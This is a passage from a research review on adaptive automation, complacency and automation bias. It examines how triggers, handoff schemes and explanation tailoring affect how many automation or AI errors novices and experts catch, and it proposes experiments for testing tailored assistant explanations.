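In Calhoun's first experiment, people did better on every type of task with adaptive automation than with a fixed level, but the trigger tended to keep the level high, which Miller regards as a risk for complacency. In the next experiment, Calhoun and colleagues made it easier for the level to fall. It stayed lower, and people still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level. Miller reports speed and accuracy as the outcomes, but accuracy can improve while people accept more of a system's mistakes, as with the made-up assistant in the first section.

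A trigger like this might sort people by ability over time, since a consistently slow operator would spend most of a session at a high level of automation. It would also sort them by strategy, because the trigger ignored accuracy and counted every kind of task equally. One participant told the experimenters about rushing through the easy task of checking the aircraft's health, which kept the level of automation low at the expense of other tasks. Miller tried to fix this by giving important tasks more weight. With 32 participants, the weighted trigger didn't significantly improve overall performance, though it surprised people less.

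Speed is a particularly poor measure of over-reliance because checking takes time. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an earlier experiment with the same simulator in which people took longer to plan routes when the automation did more of the work, because they were verifying the suggestions of an imperfect aid. A trigger based only on speed would classify this checking as difficulty and raise the level of automation. It would also classify someone who accepted every suggestion immediately as highly competent.

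It is also unclear whether matching the level of automation to performance was what helped. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, considered whether people had benefited just because the level changed, which might have kept their attention on the task. They changed the level according to performance for one group and at set times for another. Performance didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the performance-based group had more changes of level, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of matching. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up that gives each person in the control group the same sequence of levels as a partner in the adaptive group. This would separate the effect of matching the level to a person's own performance from the effect of changing it at all.

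In *Performance-Based Adaptive Automation*, Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues (2021) later compared a trigger that monitored two kinds of task with one that monitored six. Monitoring more tasks shows more broadly how someone is coping, but it still doesn't test what they know.

### More automation for a struggling operator, or less?

All of these systems gave more automation to a person who was struggling. The performance-based system in the 1996 complacency experiment instead took automation away from people who were monitoring badly. Parasuraman and colleagues describe their 2009 trigger as the method developed in 1996, and both compare a person's score with a threshold halfway through a session. However, a low score added automation in 2009 and removed it in 1996.

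The contradiction depends partly on which task the automation takes over. In the 2009 study, people were missing changes on the map, and the system identified targets for them so that they could watch the map more. In the 1996 study, people were missing malfunctions on the engine display, and the system made them do the engine task themselves. Either change could direct attention to the task people were neglecting. A designer could use both methods, as Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn did for the pilots whose automation matched their workload.

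But we can't tell from a low score alone which method a person needs. An overloaded operator might catch more failures with less to do, while a complacent one may not use the extra time to check the system. Neither more time nor a period of manual control will teach someone who lacks the necessary knowledge what a reading means. Measuring workload and performance together would help to separate these cases, and testing people without automation would help more. People who can detect a malfunction by hand but miss it when software is in charge don't lack the skill to detect it.

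It is also uncertain how much extra automation would harm a struggling operator. In Sarter and Schroeder's study, wrong information did more damage when the aid recommended a response as well as diagnosing the icing. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in military decision-making. They also cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people with the most automated aid spent longer checking its diagnoses, though they may have had more time to do so. In Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, 56 engineering students showed similar levels of complacency and automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, also recommended actions, or carried out the whole repair once the operator approved. Only the most automated aid made it harder for people to return to manual control. If the result for complacency and bias is typical, a small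 increase or decrease in automation may make little difference to over-reliance.

Assistants that tailor explanations mostly adapt in the same direction as the 2009 experiment. Li and colleagues' assistant, for example, gives novices more help than experts. But the clearest evidence that adaptive automation helps people who monitor poorly catch failures comes from a system that gave them less help, so it doesn't support giving novices more.

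### Setting the level by a lasting trait

None of these studies both set the level of automation by testing a person's skill at the task and counted how many automation failures the person caught. *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) comes closest in design. It grouped people by a lasting trait, but used a questionnaire to measure attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks, rather than testing skill.

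Thropp and colleagues recruited participants from the top and bottom quarters of 303 psychology students who filled in the questionnaire. Participants judged whether a line appeared on a screen for an eighth or a quarter of a second, or whether a tone in their earphones was short or slightly longer. They had help from a machine that was right 90% of the time. In one experiment, participants could choose the level of automation. In the other, which bears more directly on fitting automation to people, the researchers randomly assigned a level to each of 32 participants. Half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the machine's. For the other half, the machine's answer stood unless they vetoed it within three seconds.

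Both groups did better when the machine answered first, and the benefit didn't differ significantly between them. If automation should match a person's attentional control, the two groups should have done best at different levels of automation. But with only eight people in each combination of group and level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The task may also have demanded too little attention for the trait to matter, as Thropp and colleagues acknowledge.

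Their measure of performance was *d*′, which signal detection theory uses for how well someone tells targets from non-targets:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and guessing gives a *d*′ of zero. People scored 2.27 on average when the machine answered first and 1.77 when they answered first. Someone who relied on the machine completely and never vetoed its answer would have scored higher, at about 2.56 (1.28 + 1.28), by matching its hit rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 10%.

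So better performance in this experiment doesn't show that people were catching the machine's mistakes. Thropp and colleagues recorded when people pressed "Agree" or "Veto", but they report the two together, so readers can't tell how many wrong answers people rejected. To test whether fitting automation to skill reduces over-reliance, an experimenter could keep the random assignment to levels of automation, replace the questionnaire with a test of how well people do the task by hand, and count how many of the machine's wrong answers each person accepted. The results would support matching automation to skill if skilled and unskilled people accepted the fewest wrong answers at different levels.

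## Does it matter who decides when the automation changes?

Who decides affects how hard the work feels and how well people keep track of the automation. There is much less evidence that it affects how many of the automation's failures they catch. In a study by Bailey and colleagues, people who switched the automation themselves missed about as many failures as people whose automation switched on its own. Other comparisons have mostly measured performance, workload or mood. For instance, *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) examines how the two arrangements affect people's experience of working with an industrial robot.

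There is a good case for letting operators decide. They know how busy they are, and a change they started can't surprise them. But deciding adds work for someone who may already have too much to do. Letting them decide may also do little to prevent complacency, because a person who has stopped checking the gauges is unlikely to notice that it's time to start again.

### Events, performance or the operator's choice

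In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies of automation that changes during use, and drew on process-control experiments by Sauer and colleagues to compare ways of starting a change. Their experiments used the spacecraft life-support simulation in which Manzey and colleagues had measured how often people acted on wrong diagnoses. Operators in the simulation keep the cabin air within safe limits, and automation does much of the work.

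In the most direct comparison, 36 people trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in quiet and partly in noise meant to cause stress. The level of automation changed in response to events for some people and in response to their own performance for others. The rest changed it themselves.

None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance over the others. People who chose the automation level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. People with the performance-based trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups. Losing the decision can't fully explain this, because the event-based system also changed the level on its own without the same effect. People seem to have been bothered that their performance triggered the change.

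Johnson suggests that operators may worry about the system taking over whenever they falter, and may resent it if they believe they could have recovered from a small error. A user might react similarly to an AI assistant that switched to simpler explanations just after they made a mistake.

Performance-based triggers also tend to respond when nobody needs help. One comparison tested many versions of this trigger on data from three process-control experiments, with 10, 38 and 40 people. The versions differed in which task they monitored, what they counted as normal performance and how large a deviation they required. None worked convincingly, and they were generally better at avoiding missed cases than false alarms.

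False alarms can easily outnumber useful changes. Suppose an operator needs help in 10 of every 100 periods. A trigger changes the automation in 9 of those 10, but also in 18 of the 90 periods when the operator is doing fine. Two-thirds of its changes (18 of 27) are unnecessary, even though it misses only one period when the operator needs help.

In Johnson's analysis, triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest gains, and performance-based triggers gave the smallest and least consistent ones. That ranking is only a rough guide to over-reliance, because Johnson's measure of safety combines situation awareness with responses to failures, and Johnson counts changes made by either the operator or the system as "adaptive". Performance-based triggers can also work well in some tasks, as one did in the 1996 complacency experiment.

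Sauer and colleagues also tested whether operators need encouragement to use their control over the automation. Sixty people chose the level of automation under one of three conditions: they could change it freely, the system prompted them to consider a change, or the system required them to make a choice. All three conditions reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people responded sensibly to their own strain by choosing more automation when it was noisy. Requiring a choice worked slightly better than the other two conditions.

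### The work of deciding

Bailey and colleagues ran two experiments with a flight simulation much like the one Parasuraman and colleagues had used. Software monitored the gauges throughout and failed to respond to either 10% or 35% of the malfunctions, depending on the group. Only the joystick task switched between manual and automatic control.

In one experiment, brain signals controlled the switching. The system compared each person's engagement with their own average from a 20-minute practice session. To keep engagement steady, it gave the person the joystick when engagement dropped and took it back when engagement rose. In the other experiment, people pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic control, which was the average length of an automatic period in the brain-signal experiment.

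Each experiment had a control group of "yoked" partners. Each partner got exactly the same sequence of switches as someone in the main group, but the partner's own brain signals and wishes had no effect on it. This separates the effect of the switches themselves from the effect of fitting them to a person. Each experiment had 36 participants after people who couldn't do the tasks were excluded.

| | Brain signals | Their partners | Own choice | Their partners |
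|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failures missed | 13.4% | 22.9% | 11.2% | 18.3% |
| Display readings recalled correctly | 68.1% | 60.7% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

The top row shows over-reliance, calculated with the earlier formula. The two main groups differ by about two points, which wasn't a significant difference. On this evidence, whether the person or the system decided made little difference to over-reliance. The switches also never gave anyone practice at the gauges, unlike the ten minutes of manual control in the 1996 experiment, so there was less reason to expect a large effect from either arrangement.

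People who chose when to get help rated their workload 13 points higher than their partners did, although both had the same amount of help at the same moments. The extra load must therefore have come from having the choice. Their average error in controlling fuel levels was also 43% larger than their partners'. Bailey and colleagues concluded that these operators had in effect taken on the extra task of watching their own performance to judge when they needed help.

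People who used the space bar more often also did worse with the joystick and reported a higher workload. This may be because people who were struggling had more reason to ask for help, so it doesn't show that switching hurt them. Most people asked for very little help and had the joystick automated only about 7% of the time. The ten-second limit probably made choosing more of a burden, because anyone who wanted a minute of help had to press the space bar six times. A lasting setting, such as a reading level a user picks once for an assistant, should take far less attention.

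The brain-based system's most promising result concerned people prone to complacency. Before the first experiment, participants filled in a 20-item questionnaire about their attitudes to everyday automated devices, which Bailey and colleagues used to split them into high-complacency and low-complacency groups. At the end of each 15-minute trial, the screen went blank and participants reported the last readings on five of the displays around the main tasks. The high-complacency group got 54.5% right, and the low-complacency group got 73.3% right.

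This gap depended on how the switching worked. The high and low groups recalled similar amounts when their own brain signals controlled the joystick task, but among the yoked partners, the complacency-prone people recalled less. Bailey and colleagues think this suggests that a brain-based system can offset a complacent attitude by keeping people engaged.

The evidence for that is weak. The reported significant differences are between complacency-prone partners and the two less complacent groups, not between complacency-prone people with and without the working system. Each group had only about nine people. The benefit was in remembering readings, and the experiment found no significant benefit in catching the software's failures.

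### Losing track of who is doing what

When control of a task shifts without the operator's involvement, the operator can lose track of which tasks are theirs. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, measured this confusion directly in two experiments for NASA. Students kept two water reservoirs within limits while resetting gauges that went too high and clicking on a bar when it turned red. A computer could take over the gauges, and Montgomery counted a mode error if a student tried to reset one while the computer was in control. A mode error is an action that fits a different mode from the one the system is in.

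Seventeen students took part in the first experiment, and each tried every arrangement. When they made all the switches themselves, mode errors occurred in 1.4% of the screen updates under automation. The rate was 6.1% when the computer took over the gauges and the student decided when to take them back, and 9.4% when the computer made both changes. The computer announced each of its changes with a tone and a message, so announcements alone didn't prevent these errors.

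In the second experiment, with 18 students, the computer signalled when to switch but the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the on-screen message, it changed colour and eventually turned red. Students made no more mode errors this way than when the computer took over by itself but left them to switch back. Montgomery infers that taking part in the change helped people keep track of it. This is plausible, but the inference relies on comparing two experiments with different participants and slightly different tasks.

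Students who had full control used the automation least and dealt with 86% of the gauge events, compared with 95% when the computer took over in response to performance on all the tasks. But the scoring rewarded only the gauges they reset by hand, so they had a reason to avoid the automation. Montgomery also describes no failures of the automation, so a student who left the computer in charge all the time would have had no failures to miss. The experiments therefore can't show whether letting people decide when the automation changes reduces over-reliance.

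A similar confusion could arise with an assistant that tailors its explanations. Suppose the assistant at first warns the data engineer whenever a change might break her reports. After she uses a few technical terms, it classifies her as an expert and drops the warnings to keep its replies short. If she doesn't know it has changed, she may take the missing warning as a sign that renaming the field is safe.

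### A test with army pilots

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested both who makes the change and how much the system reveals about it. Twenty-four US Army aviators, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, did four tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and managing fuel. The automation could do any of these tasks, but the researchers set it to score about 85% on tracking and 80% on the others, roughly what a novice might manage.

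The system estimated workload from the tasks active at each moment, not by measuring the pilots' state. When the estimate crossed an upper limit, the system picked a task to automate. With voluntary handoff, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest the change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the system made the change and the pilot couldn't reverse it. Each pilot used each type of handoff twice, once with a panel showing the workload estimate and its limits and once without it, for ten minutes each time.

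These are the results for the two kinds of handoff, averaged over the sessions with and without the panel:

| | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about understanding the situation | 63.5% correct | 83.5% correct |
| Questions about what was on the screen | 64% correct | 55.5% correct |
| Time relying on automation | 10% | 12% |
| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 25.6% | 13.0% |
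| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.6 | 60.8 |

The 20-point gain in understanding is the clearest result, but it is partly what one would expect from the questions. Vogl and colleagues give the example of asking which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and people who flipped the switches themselves have an obvious advantage in answering that. Pilots did significantly worse with voluntary handoff on questions about what was currently on the screen. Reliance and self-rated workload didn't differ significantly. The workload result contrasts with Bailey and colleagues' result, perhaps because these pilots could accept or ignore a suggestion and didn't have to judge for themselves when they needed help.

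The pilots looked at the automated fuel task about half as much when they had agreed to the automation. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, on the view that people who keep watching a task don't trust the system doing it. But automation that scores 80% gives people good reason to keep watching, so looking less could also be a sign of complacency. The difference could also partly reflect how long the fuel task was automated in each condition. The experiment didn't measure how many of the automation's errors the pilots caught, so we can't tell whether agreeing to the automation improved their judgment or made them complacent.

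A similar worry applies to any system that asks permission. A person who has agreed to a change may feel less need to check what follows, because the decision now seems partly their own. The pilots' results don't rule this out.

Vogl and colleagues' conclusions about the panel conflict with their own averages. They conclude that it increased workload and made it harder to anticipate what would happen next, and they recommend hiding it by default in demanding phases of flight. But pilots correctly answered 63% of the questions about what would happen next with the panel, compared with 28.5% without it. Pilots also had a better multitasking score with the panel and rated their workload about the same. Until someone resolves that discrepancy, the study is weak evidence against telling people why a system has changed.

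### Changes at the wrong moment

A system that makes its own changes has to time them well. One way to test whether timing affects failure detection is to give people the same changes at moments unrelated to their state, as Bailey and colleagues did with yoked partners. The partners missed more failures in both experiments, by 9.5 points in one and 7.1 in the other. Neither difference was significant, but with 18 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

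Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn's pilot experiment with "clumsy" automation suggests the same. Bad timing seems to have cancelled the benefit of manual control without leaving people worse off than with steady automation. Wilson and Russell's result for randomly timed help is also consistent with this, although it concerns task performance rather than missed failures.

Even well-timed help does little if it helps with the wrong task. Sixty students drove a simulated robot vehicle along a route while looking for armed people in a video feed and watching a map for changes. The map task alternated between easy and hard. One group sometimes had a sound that signaled map changes, and the other sometimes had automatic steering. Each person tried the help both always on and switched on and off according to the difficulty of the map task.

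The sound helped with the task that was getting harder, and heart-rate measurements suggested that the students were under less strain when it came and went than when it was always on. For automatic steering, the measurements suggested more strain when it came and went. Steering was never the difficult part, so switching the automation on and off gave the students something else to adjust to without relieving the pressure on their eyes. Their own workload ratings didn't show the same pattern.

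The adaptive help in this experiment was poorly timed. The difficulty changed every six minutes, apart from shorter periods at the start and end, and the help changed three minutes later to imitate the time a real system would need to detect the change. The level of help therefore matched the level of difficulty for exactly half of each 24-minute session, no better than chance. Students with the sound noticed 50.3% of map changes when it came and went and 59.7% when it was always on, which is unsurprising because the intermittent sound was on only half the time. The sound never gave a false alert or missed a change, so this experiment couldn't measure over-reliance either.

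A designer can shorten such a delay, but a system that reacts to every dip in performance will switch back and forth more often. Montgomery compared a trigger that responded as soon as performance crossed a threshold with one that responded only if performance kept getting worse over two screen updates. Students scored more points with the slower trigger (1,577 against 1,377) and made fewer mode errors when the main task was moderately difficult. Much of the points advantage came from the scoring rule that favoured manual work, and the advantage was no longer significant once Montgomery gave credit for gauges the computer had reset. Students with the slower trigger also spent about a fifth less time under automation, which may help explain why they made fewer mode errors.

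## Is changing an explanation like changing the level of automation?

Usually it isn't. Adaptive automation changes who does part of a task, while an assistant that tailors its explanations normally does the same part of the task for everyone and words the result differently. The engine task from the flight simulations and the question about renaming a field differ in most of the ways that matter for catching errors:

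| | Engine task with a spell of manual control | Question to an assistant that tailors explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Whether software or a person looks after the gauges | The detail, vocabulary and difficulty of the reply |
| What the person still has to do | Catch the software's failures, or do the whole task during the manual spell | Decide whether to accept the answer, whatever its wording |
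| How failures show themselves | A pointer moves away from its usual place | A false sentence looks like the true ones around it |
| How soon feedback comes | The fault clears within ten seconds, whether or not the person responds | Perhaps days later, when a report breaks, or never |
| Other tasks competing for attention | Joystick and fuel, all the time | Often none |

The biggest difference is probably how easy failures are to notice. Anyone who knows the display can see at a glance that a pointer is in the wrong place, but a wrong answer can look better than a right one. In an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an LLM's answers without explanations or sources agreed with wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with right ones 67.2% of the time, and they spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers chose the questions because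 most people get them wrong, so the gap is unlikely to be typical.

The trainee's reply and the engineer's reply are both at level 4 on the ten-level scale, a suggestion the user can ignore. Replacing jargon with a spreadsheet comparison also doesn't change who does each stage of the work. For both users, the assistant gathers the information, analyses it and recommends an action, and the user decides and renames the field.

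Some tailoring does shift work between the user and the assistant. Li and colleagues' assistant gives novices step-by-step directions, so the trainee no longer has to plan the change herself, but the engineer still does. An assistant could also give part of the analysis back to the engineer by asking her, before it answers, what she expects to happen to her reports. That would change the level of automation, but it isn't what people usually mean by an explanation suited to the reader.

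### Treating information as a form of automation

The best case for applying adaptive automation research to explanations comes from engineers at Purdue University. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) argue that a decision aid can adapt by changing its transparency, meaning how much raw or processed information it gives people. The argument is reasonable, since someone who can see the evidence can do some of the judging that the aid would otherwise do alone.

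In their experiment, people searched 15 simulated buildings per mission for gunmen and chose light or heavy armour before entering each one. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but anyone wearing light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and its recommendations were right 70% of the time. At low transparency, people saw only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed. High transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building, which people could judge for themselves.

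Akash and colleagues couldn't stop people before every building to ask how much they trusted the robot, so they estimated trust with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the relevant state is hidden. The model treats trust and workload as either high or low. The researchers estimated trust from whether the person followed the robot's recommendation, and workload from how long the person took to respond. Both states can change from one building to the next, with probabilities that depend on the transparency, the recommendation and whether the robot's last recommendation was right. The researchers estimated the probabilities using data from 196 people.

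The estimate of trust can swing very quickly. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow about 97.9% of recommendations, people with low trust reject about 99.7%, and the probability that someone starts with high trust is 87%. If that person rejects a recommendation, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of high trust, ignoring any change in trust between buildings:

(0.871 × 0.021) ÷ (0.871 × 0.021 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13

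A single rejection therefore lowers the estimate from 87% to 13%. "Trust" in this model is nearly the same as what the person has just done, and the estimate is the same whether someone agreed out of trust or studied the images and reached the same conclusion.

The system then picks the transparency with the best expected reward:

reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Both rewards are negative because they count seconds lost. ζ sets how much good decisions matter compared with quick ones. With ζ at 0.5, the system never used high transparency, because it slowed people down too much. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, the system showed the thermal images when the person very probably had high trust in the robot, to keep them from following it too readily.

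Akash and colleagues tried the three settings with another 197 people. Constant high transparency, which showed everyone the thermal images all the time, led to the best decisions, but people made them slowly. The adaptive versions fell between constant low and constant high transparency in both decision quality and speed. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. Adapting the information let designers trade accuracy against speed, but it didn't lead to better decisions than showing everyone all the evidence.

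The decision reward is also a poor measure of over-reliance. Without the images, someone who follows every recommendation loses eight seconds per building on average, while someone who always wears heavy armour loses seven. The cautious person does better by rejecting every "safe" report, even though 70% of those reports are right. A system could therefore score better on this reward just by making people distrust the robot. The response-time reward has the opposite fault, since it penalises people for looking at the images. A response longer than about 1.2 seconds counts as evidence of high workload, although the person may be checking the images.

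Even so, the experiment suggests that an explanation could work like adaptive automation if it gives people evidence to check a recommendation against, as the robot's thermal images did. An assistant would do something similar if it listed the engineer's reports that use the old field name, but a spreadsheet comparison gives the trainee nothing to check the false claim against. The robot also adapted to people's apparent readiness to agree, giving the most evidence to those who seemed readiest at the higher settings of ζ, whereas an assistant that tailors by expertise would give the engineer a short reply however readily she agreed.

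Extra information can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing people how unsure an LLM was. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, but they didn't check its answers elsewhere any more than before. Marking uncertainty in the relations an answer asserted made people check elsewhere less, perhaps because they took the markings to mean the answer had already been checked.

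### Changing the level for novices and experts

*Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) reports an experiment that did change the person's share of the decision and compared the effects on novices and experts. Eleven physicians and ten medical students used two versions of a decision aid to diagnose forearm fractures in children and choose treatments. One version, at level 4, recommended a single diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons for them. The other, which de Vries and colleagues classify as level 3, let users propose diagnoses and gave feedback on each. Medical experts scripted everything the aid displayed, and they made it wrong in 3 of the 12 cases.

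De Vries and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups and rejected all their hypotheses. Their closest measure of over-reliance was accuracy when the aid was wrong. Novices apparently did worse on these cases with the less automated version, while experts did slightly better. The difference between the groups was 0.57 standard deviations (*p* = 0.211). An experiment would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

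The note under the results table assigns positive scores to the less automated version, which contradicts the text and the stated method of subtracting one score from the other. The text is probably right about the direction, because it fits the subtraction.

If a larger experiment confirmed the result, it would count against the idea that people check more whenever they are given more of the work. Feedback on your own diagnosis is most useful if you can produce a sensible diagnosis. A student who can't may depend on the feedback as heavily as on a recommendation.

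### Cheap to understand, expensive to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. People can do the task themselves, verify the AI's answer or accept it without effort, and they weigh the costs and benefits of each, often without being aware of it. In a simplified version of this account, a person checks an answer when

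*c* < *q* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of checking, *q* is how likely the person thinks it is that the answer is wrong, and *L* is what accepting a wrong answer would cost them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and the AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also drew its path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

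Without the drawn path, over-reliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in hard ones, where solving the maze unaided took much more work than following a line. A written path ("left, up, right" and so on) was no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the line changed colour after going through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

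People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Because the AI was wrong a fifth of the time, a reliable check was worth an average of about 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower.

These results seem to favour tailored explanations, since explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance. But in a maze, understanding the explanation and verifying the answer are almost the same act. You follow the line and look for a wall. For the trainee they are separate jobs, so her cost of checking has two parts:

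cost of checking = cost of understanding the explanation + cost of verifying the answer

Suppose the trainee needs six minutes to understand a technical reply and one minute to understand a tailored one. Either way, she needs another 20 minutes to find a report that uses the field and test it, so tailoring cuts her total checking time from 26 minutes to 21. The engineer already knows which report to open and can verify the answer in two minutes. If she needs three minutes to read a beginner's explanation and half a minute to read a short one, tailoring halves her total from 5 minutes to 2.5. If both women think the risk of an error justifies three minutes of checking, tailoring will lead only the engineer to start checking. On the cost-benefit account, tailored wording is therefore most likely to encourage checking among people who can already verify the answer quickly.

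In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help people make decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. They classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation made verification possible, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, this happened in only three, and in those three people did just as well without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations made verification possible, and many of the experiments used highlighted features or data, which are quite unlike a chat reply.

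They add that people need some knowledge of a task to verify an answer. A drawn path helps only someone who knows that paths can't go through walls. Rewording a reply can't fully replace such knowledge, and *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives a related reason to doubt that rewording is enough. It measures whether an LLM's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and concludes that improving the justifications on this measure requires outside information suited to the subject.

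Simpler wording may also make people think an error is less likely. Researchers at the University of Cologne found that people understood simplified video summaries of scientific studies better, but also found them more credible and felt more able to evaluate the studies themselves, according to the German news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* describes a similar result from the University of Münster, where readers of articles for the general public trusted their own judgment more, and felt less need to consult someone knowledgeable, than readers of articles for experts. In the inequality, halving *c* has no effect if the reader also halves *q*. Neither study involved an AI assistant, but the trainee's easy, friendly reply could plausibly have the same effect.

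The account predicts that clearer wording reduces over-reliance when the original wording made checking difficult. One test is to include errors that people can't detect without outside information. If clearer wording reduced over-reliance just as much for these errors as for others, and people looked nothing up, easier checking couldn't be the reason.

### Guidance that helps novices and hinders experts

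Learning research offers a more direct argument for matching explanations to knowledge. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviews evidence that guidance which helps novices can become useless or harmful as they learn more. Kalyuga attributes this to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time. A novice without guidance has to search for a solution by trial and error, which can use up that capacity. Experts can treat many details as one familiar unit. If they also get detailed guidance, they have to match it with what they already know, which takes up capacity they could have used elsewhere.

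The effect is fairly well established for learning. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a post on the education blog Learning & the Brain, summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with a little, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while students with more knowledge did better with less support, by about 0.43.

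Learning well from an explanation is different from noticing that it's wrong. According to Kalyuga, guidance can substitute for a novice's missing knowledge by specifying exactly what to do. This is useful when the guidance is right, but if the trainee's numbered steps rest on a false claim, she will learn that claim efficiently from a well-designed explanation.

The same theory can support opposite predictions for the engineer. A short reply might leave her more working memory to compare its claims with what she knows. But matching a long reply against her own knowledge, which learning researchers count as wasted effort, might also help her notice the contradiction. Measuring how much she learned wouldn't show which happened.

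Experts may also need a different kind of help, rather than just less of the same help. In *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026), novices inserted a needle into a model more accurately when the display showed its trajectory. Experts got no comparable benefit from the trajectory, but with another cue, a window, they finished about 12% faster and pulled the needle back about half as often. The researchers suggest that experts used the window to confirm their alignment quickly. An equivalent for the engineer would be a link to the affected reports.

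Kalyuga also defines expertise as fluency in a particular kind of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at paper folding. The engineer might know databases thoroughly and still be a novice with the program that builds her company's reports. Based on the expertise reversal effect, the longer explanation would then suit her better for this question.

### What each mechanism predicts

Experiments on adaptive automation suggest five mechanisms that might also reduce over-reliance on an assistant. Researchers could test each one by planting errors in an assistant's replies and counting how many people accept:

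| Mechanism | Does a tailored explanation contain it? | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual spells | No, because the assistant still answers every question | Answering some questions unaided makes knowledgeable users accept fewer errors afterwards | They accept as many errors as users who had an answer every time |
| Exposure to failures | Only by chance, if clearer wording reveals an error | Users accept fewer errors once they have caught the assistant in one | Catching an error makes no difference to later replies |
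| Relief of workload | Yes, if the reply takes less effort to read | Tailoring helps most when users are busy, because they spend the time they save on checking | Tailoring helps just as much when users have nothing else to do |
| Individual thresholds | Partly, because the setting is individual but follows estimated knowledge | Users accept fewer errors with their own setting than with someone else's | Both settings lead to the same over-reliance |
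| User control | Only if users can change the setting | Choosing the setting makes little difference to over-reliance | Users who choose accept clearly fewer errors than partners who get the same explanations |

The prediction about periods of manual work is based on the ten minutes of manual control that Parasuraman and colleagues tested. It covers only knowledgeable users because their participants could already do the engine task. If tailored wording alone produced as large an improvement, people would not need to do the work themselves, and periods of manual work would matter much less for assistants.

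The effect of seeing the assistant fail could easily be mistaken for an effect of tailoring. Suppose clearer replies help the engineer find an error in the first week, and she checks more afterwards. Her over-reliance would fall, but a badly written reply with an obvious mistake might have had the same effect. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing how much people rely on the first replies they receive, before anyone has found an error, and by arranging for some users of standard explanations to find an error too.

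Reducing workload is the only mechanism that tailored explanations clearly involve, and its link with over-reliance is uncertain. The pilots whose automation matched their workload caught more failures, but they had also spent time flying manually. People can use the time they save for something other than checking the answer, such as asking the next question. Researchers would therefore need to record whether participants open a report or consult another source. If reading time falls and checking doesn't rise, the easier explanation has made users faster but not more careful.

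To test individual thresholds, researchers could use yoked partners, as Bailey and colleagues did, and pair each novice with an expert. In half the pairs, each person would get explanations set for them, and in the rest, partners would swap explanations. Random swaps would work less well, because many novices would get another novice's explanation and notice no difference. Wilson and Russell's individual thresholds improved task performance, but people may well prefer their own setting, work faster with it and still accept just as many errors.

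The prediction about user control is the most tentative because it is based on a comparison of two separate experiments by Bailey and colleagues. Those participants chose when to get help with the joystick, whereas an assistant's user may ask for a simpler explanation because something in the reply doesn't make sense. That user could then go on to check the reply, so user control might help more with an assistant than in a cockpit.

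## Do AI explanations affect novices and experts differently?

They seem to, though the evidence is stronger for novices than for experts. A fluent explanation can make people with little knowledge accept an AI's mistakes more often. In the largest experiment, physicians lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, but their accuracy was already very low. None of these experiments adapted explanations to the individual, so the results bear on whether people with different levels of expertise need different explanations, and only indirectly on whether tailored explanations would work.

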